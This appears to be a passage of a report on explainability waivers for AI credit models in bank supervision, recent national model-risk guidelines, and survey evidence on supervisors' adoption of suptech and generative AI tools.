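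This evidence narrows the case for waivers without removing it. If a simpler model does equally well, the opaque one fails the paper's test and gets no waiver. On the remaining datasets, a more accurate credit model could still prevent losses and identify reliable borrowers whom a simpler model would reject.

It is harder to prove that a model is better. A bank might test a model on data from years of low unemployment and get excellent results, even though the model relies on patterns that disappear in a recession. Holding back part of the same data for testing would not reveal this. Understanding why the model makes its predictions might, but a waiver would apply to models that are not fully understood.

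In 2021, the EU insurance authority advised preferring explainable models, even at some loss of performance, and otherwise adding other controls. That was more cautious than the position of Restoy and his co-authors, though they also started with a preference for explainable models in critical activities. The disagreement is mainly about how much better a less explainable model must perform to justify an exception. Restoy and his co-authors did not say what would count as significantly better.

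### Can safeguards replace an explanation?

Safeguards can partly replace an explanation. A bank that uses AI to detect card fraud soon learns which flagged payments were fraudulent, so it can notice when the model gets worse without knowing exactly how it works. Monitoring is much less informative for lending, because loans may take years to default and the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

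Repeated testing can show that a model is consistent, but a consistent model can still discriminate. Human reviewers have little basis for overruling a recommendation if they cannot see the reasons for it. A bank needs a measurable warning sign to trigger an automatic halt, and something to use once the model stops. The PRA suggested that firms have fallback models approved in advance, and warned that checking a self-updating model every six months may not be enough.

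None of these measures gives rejected applicants a reason for the decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves wanted model risk guidelines to cover simple explanations for customers and ways to complain. The case for a waiver is therefore stronger for internal risk models, whose results a bank can check against later events, than for models used to make decisions about individual customers.

Supervisors would also have to decide whether a model only narrowly misses the explainability standard, although the paper notes that there is no accepted way to measure how good an explanation is. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues called on authorities to train their staff to assess what firms submit, and admitted that even interpretable models can be hard to understand. Without that expertise, a supervisor might grant a waiver because the firm's tests look impressive, or refuse one because the model is unfamiliar.

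### How others responded

Early coverage mostly summarised the paper. Central Banking's *AI 'explainability' a growing problem for supervisors* emphasised the need for better guidance, and Global Relay described the search for a middle ground between performance and explainability.

CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss commentary on banking law, is more favourable. It describes a paradox in which applying existing rules strictly would effectively ban the most advanced models and deprive banks of potentially better tools. It welcomes the proposal as a possible framework for banks, but is cautious about the idea of a limited explainability gap.

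### What national rules say now

The paper's list of national guidelines soon became outdated. It reviewed the 2023 draft of a guideline from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which published the final version on 11 September 2025, three days after the paper appeared, as the law firm Blakes reported. The new rules take effect on 1 May 2027 and cover all models used by federally regulated financial institutions, including those from outside suppliers, according to Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23 for AI governance* (2025). In its letter on *Guideline E-23*, OSFI said it had added guidance on explainability throughout a model's life because respondents to its consultation asked for it. Canada thus did much of what Restoy and his co-authors recommended, but given the timing, their paper is very unlikely to have been the reason.

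The UK has kept its general approach. The PRA's *SS1/23* (2023), in force since May 2024, covers every model that informs business decisions at firms permitted to calculate capital with their own models. It treats AI as part of model risk, without a separate AI rulebook. The PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) has also required these firms to assess their stress-test models against *SS1/23* since 16 April 2026. Breeden and Woods, two senior Bank of England officials, told the Chancellor that most participants in the PRA's AI roundtables saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI.

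The United States took a different approach on 17 April 2026, when federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance that the paper had reviewed (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a handbook that the paper had cited on explainability. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank simply for failing to follow it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. When a model's theory is hard to evaluate, a bank may find it more practical to use interpretability measures or compare the model with others.

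This guidance therefore sets no explainability standard from which a US bank would need a waiver. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, leaving banks to choose suitable controls for them through their general risk management. The regulators planned to ask banks how they use these systems but had not done so by July 2026, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

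## What did the institute find about supervisors' own use of AI?

Supervisors have built many tools that use AI or other new technology, but the institute's staff found that far fewer had become essential. In a 2024 survey, only about half of the authorities that responded had a tool they could not do without, and most of the benefit came from doing familiar work faster. Jermy Prenio wrote or co-wrote the institute's main papers on the subject from 2018 onwards, and Restoy was not an author of any of them.

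### Which tools count as suptech?

The Monetary Authority of Singapore coined the word suptech in 2017 for supervisors' use of innovative technology. In *Innovative technology in financial supervision (suptech)*, Broeders and Prenio (2018) divided suptech tools into those that collect data and those that analyse it. The National Bank of Rwanda, for example, pulled data directly from the computer systems of the firms it supervised instead of waiting for them to file reports. The Australian securities regulator used a system to monitor trading in real time and alert staff to anything unusual. Broeders and Prenio concluded that suptech could make supervision cheaper and more effective, but also brought operational risks and legal problems.

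*The SupTech Generations* (di Castri, Kulenkampff and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 38 institutions about their suptech plans. The word "innovative" in the definition of suptech left room for confusion. About a tenth of the responses described ordinary IT upgrades, according to BFA Global's *The Emergence of ‘SupTech’*, an article by one of the paper's authors. To make the distinction clearer, the paper sorts supervisors' technology into four generations and calls only the last two suptech.

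| Generation | What marks it | Suptech? |
|---|---|---|
| First | Staff enter and check data by hand, often in spreadsheets, and produce fixed reports | No |
| Second | Software automates some of the manual and paper-based work | No |
| Third | Big data systems handle more detailed, varied and frequent data and can support predictions | Yes |
| Fourth | AI analyses the data, usually on top of a big data system | Yes |

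Suppose a supervisor asks banks to upload a spreadsheet to a website instead of emailing it. This may save a lot of time, but the supervisor still has the same information and can do little more with it, so the change does not count as suptech. Such upgrades still matter because most AI models need large amounts of reliable data. An authority that keeps its data in dozens of unconnected files has to sort them out before it can use these models.

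In 2019 most suptech was unfinished. About a third of the projects in the survey were experiments and another third were in development.

### A network of active authorities

Much of the institute's evidence comes from the Informal Suptech Network, a forum for sharing experience that the institute set up in 2018. Authorities that answered its 2024 survey included the ECB, the Central Bank of Brazil, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Guernsey's small financial regulator. Members also contributed to papers published between 2019 and 2022 on money laundering, regulatory reporting, insurance and supervision during the pandemic.

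Those papers mostly covered how authorities experimented with and developed tools. In *Peering through the hype*, Prenio (2024) looked at what happened after the tools were developed. Network members had mentioned that supervisors did not always accept them. Prenio also cited a 2023 assessment of how the ECB reviews banks, which Restoy wrote with three co-authors, as evidence that an authority can develop a good analytical tool and still have staff extracting the data by hand.

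The network is useful for learning what advanced users do, but it's a poor guide to supervisors in general. Prenio acknowledged that its members are the authorities most active in suptech. In the 2024 survey, 66% of them had a suptech strategy, compared with 26% in a broader set of 112 authorities that Cambridge's SupTech Lab and a technology company, Digital Transformation Solutions, surveyed the same year.

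### Why half the authorities had no critical tool

In 2023 the institute and the BIS Innovation Hub, which develops experimental technology for central banks, surveyed 50 authorities. Of these, 47 had suptech projects and 44 had deployed at least one tool. To find out whether supervisors relied on such tools, Prenio surveyed the network in February and March 2024, received 32 responses and interviewed eight authorities with active programmes.

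In this survey, 72% of the authorities said they had successfully deployed at least one tool. Only those authorities had assessed whether their tools succeeded, and all of them reported a success. The other 28% had not checked, so the 72% is not a success rate.

Almost all the authorities that assessed a tool's success looked at how much people used it. About half looked at whether the intended users knew about it, and more than a third looked at how much time it saved. Only a small minority counted the supervisory problems it identified. A tool could therefore be judged a success because supervisors used it often, even if it never helped them find a problem.

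Prenio also asked about critical suptech tools, meaning those that supervisors cannot do without for all or part of a supervisory process. Only 53% of the authorities had one. This is a stricter test than whether a tool is used, although it still relies on authorities' judgement of their own tools. Almost two thirds of the authorities with critical tools had one for assessing financial risk, compared with fewer than half of those with successful tools. Prenio inferred that financial risk tools were hard to build but could matter a lot once they worked.

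The interviews help explain why supervisors came to rely on some tools and neglected others.

| Tool | Part of normal supervision? | What helped or hindered it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning check for loans that small lenders had put in the wrong risk category | Yes | It could examine a lender's whole portfolio much faster than staff could check a sample |
| Language tool that screens questionnaires from prospective bank directors | Yes | The authority built it into its main information system |
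| Tool that analyses the minutes of board meetings | No | It had learned from few minutes, and supervisors had to ask a separate data unit to run it |
| Single store of all supervisory data | No | Many supervisors wanted to use it, but few knew the necessary query language |
| Tool that monitors public opinion of banks on social media | No | It added a new task, and some platforms had blocked automated data collection |

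The tools that became critical usually sped up a step supervisors already had to take. They also worked with the authority's other systems and used detailed data it had collected for years. When a tool created extra work, supervisors had to be convinced that the work was worth doing. Some supervisors distrusted tools that seemed to cast doubt on their judgement. One authority blamed a lack of confidence for the slow uptake of software that drafted internal reports and letters to firms.

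An AI model trained to spot one kind of risk may miss the same risk when it has a new cause, because the training data contains nothing like it. If supervisors expect the model to catch everything, they may lose confidence in it the first time it misses something, or not look for the problem themselves. Prenio therefore wanted authorities to explain what each tool could not do.

These explanations are plausible, but eight interviews cannot show how much each factor matters. The authorities chose which of their tools to discuss, and a useful tool may get a good interface because supervisors already want it.

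Prenio concluded that suptech had made existing ways of supervising more efficient without yet creating new ones. He also suggested that international projects start from the steps that supervisors in many countries have in common. The BIS Innovation Hub had instead built experimental tools around topics such as climate risk and stablecoins, and national authorities might struggle to fit those tools into their own procedures.

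### Do strategies produce more tools?

In the 2024 survey, authorities with a suptech strategy were more likely to have critical tools, but a sample of 32 is too small to separate the effect of the strategy from other differences between authorities. *Making suptech work* (Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2025) examined a larger group. Prenio was one of its four authors, but the BIS published it in its own working paper series, not as an institute paper.

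The researchers used data on 112 authorities in 97 countries from the 2024 Cambridge survey. The survey covered 104 possible uses of suptech, from anti-money-laundering checks to climate risk. Authorities had deployed about seven tools on average, but many had none and one had 45. The researchers therefore first estimated the chance that an authority had any tools, and then the number of tools among those with at least one.

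In the second step, Gambacorta and colleagues considered strategies for digital transformation, data management and suptech. They reported that authorities with all three used about 20 more tools than authorities without them. The underlying estimate for the combination was 24.3 deployed tools. Each strategy on its own was associated with roughly eight or nine fewer deployed tools, which the researchers took as a sign that one isolated plan was not enough.

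The study does not show that writing three strategies causes an authority to deploy more tools. An authority with 30 tools may write strategies because it needs to manage them. Committed leaders or a large technology budget could also lead an authority both to write strategies and to deploy more tools. The researchers allowed for differences in size, region, type of authority and financial development, but not in leadership or budget. They also observed each authority only once, so they could not see whether the number of tools rose after a strategy began. This evidence is too weak to support their claim that the strategies were "instrumental" in reducing practical obstacles.

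The size of the estimate is also uncertain. Only 29 of the 112 authorities had a suptech strategy, so at most 29 could have had all three, and a few very active ones may have strongly affected the result. Having a dedicated suptech unit was associated with 6.5 more deployed tools, but the same question of cause and effect applies.

The data on AI are even more limited. Of the 76 authorities that answered the questions about it, 26 were exploring or piloting AI tools and only five had fully deployed them. Authorities that used a public cloud (computing power rented from an outside provider) were about 47 percentage points more likely to be doing something with AI than those with no cloud, but only five of the 45 authorities in that comparison used a public cloud.

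### Does suptech change what banks do?

Counting tools does not measure whether banks become safer, and the best evidence on that comes from outside the institute. Hans Degryse, Cédric Huylebroek and Bernardus Van Doornik used data from the Central Bank of Brazil to study how banks responded when the central bank's suptech tools led supervisors to question them. The banks revealed inconsistencies in their risk reporting, then reduced lending to less creditworthy firms. Gambacorta and colleagues cite this research as evidence that scrutiny can reduce risk-taking even without formal enforcement action.

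The finding suggests that suptech can do more than save time, which is the benefit most authorities measure. However, it concerns tools and supervisors working together. A warning that nobody follows up gives a bank little reason to change, and Prenio noted that suptech cannot make supervisors more willing to act. The result may also be hard to repeat elsewhere, because Brazil's central bank has unusually detailed data on individual loans. Less lending to weaker firms is not always a benefit either, since some of them would have repaid.

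### Generative AI is common but rarely essential

Generative AI could remove one of the obstacles Prenio had found, because it lets supervisors question a database in ordinary language instead of learning to program. For *Starting with the basics*, Prenio (2025) surveyed the network again between January and March 2025, and 42 authorities responded. Of these, 32 were experimenting with generative AI, developing applications or using them in supervision, including 12 that were already using them. Only one had an application that supervisors needed to complete a supervisory process. At the others, use was mostly optional.

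Supervisors mainly used AI to draft, translate and summarise documents, often through public products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Authorities were also developing chatbots that answer questions about their rules. These chatbots retrieve relevant passages from the authority's own documents and use them to write an answer, with references that a supervisor can check.

More ambitious projects would assess what firms submit. One authority was developing a tool for recovery plans, in which large banks set out how they would restore their finances in a crisis. The tool checks whether a plan contains the required elements, explains its findings and flags what needs further review, while supervisors make the final evaluation. Supervisors could not yet run the tool themselves and received its results in a spreadsheet. A similar arrangement had held back the earlier tool for board minutes.

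Another authority was trying again to analyse board minutes, this time with a large language model, to see how far each director dominated the discussion and how opinions differed. Better language models may handle the varied formats and complex wording that the earlier tool could not, but the authority still had to find a secure way to process these sensitive documents.

The authorities most often named inaccurate answers and reluctant users as the obstacles to making generative AI part of supervision. Yet some expected it to give them more accurate information, which surprised Prenio. He suggested that they worried less about errors when they used the system only as a reference tool. Errors matter more when a supervisor has to justify a decision against a bank, and the difficulty of explaining AI models, discussed earlier, then affects the supervisor too.

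Outside the network, adoption was less advanced. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, in a 2026 article for S&P Global, reported results from the Cambridge survey's 2025 edition, which covered 148 supervisors:

| Stage of generative AI use | Share of supervisors |
|---|---|
| Not yet applicable to their work | 36% |
| Initial exploration | 30% |
| Pilots | 16% |
| Limited deployment | 16% |
| Sustained deployment with continuous improvement | 2% |

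By comparison, 30% of financial firms said they had fully deployed generative AI. Prenio had found no marked difference between authorities in advanced and emerging economies, but this may reflect who belongs to the network. In the wider Cambridge survey, 85% of authorities in advanced economies and 53% of those in emerging and developing economies used some kind of suptech, according to Starling Insights' *Closing the Gap in AI-Powered SupTech* (2026).

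Other recent surveys give higher figures, partly because they ask about all kinds of AI. Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 130 regulatory authorities for the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* and found that 20% had moved beyond pilots, half the share among financial firms. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) found that about three quarters of authorities used AI in supervision, up from 24.2% a year earlier. Only 35 institutions provided data, and the most common use was summarising documents. An authority can count as a user in such a survey if its staff summarise reports with a chatbot, even if it has not changed how it supervises banks.

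Supervisors have also begun to test AI agents. One central bank told Fernández and colleagues that an agent had cut the time needed to review a firm's risks from a week to less than a day, and could identify problems that people might miss. However, in the survey by Garvey and colleagues, 63% of regulators said it was difficult to measure the value of AI.
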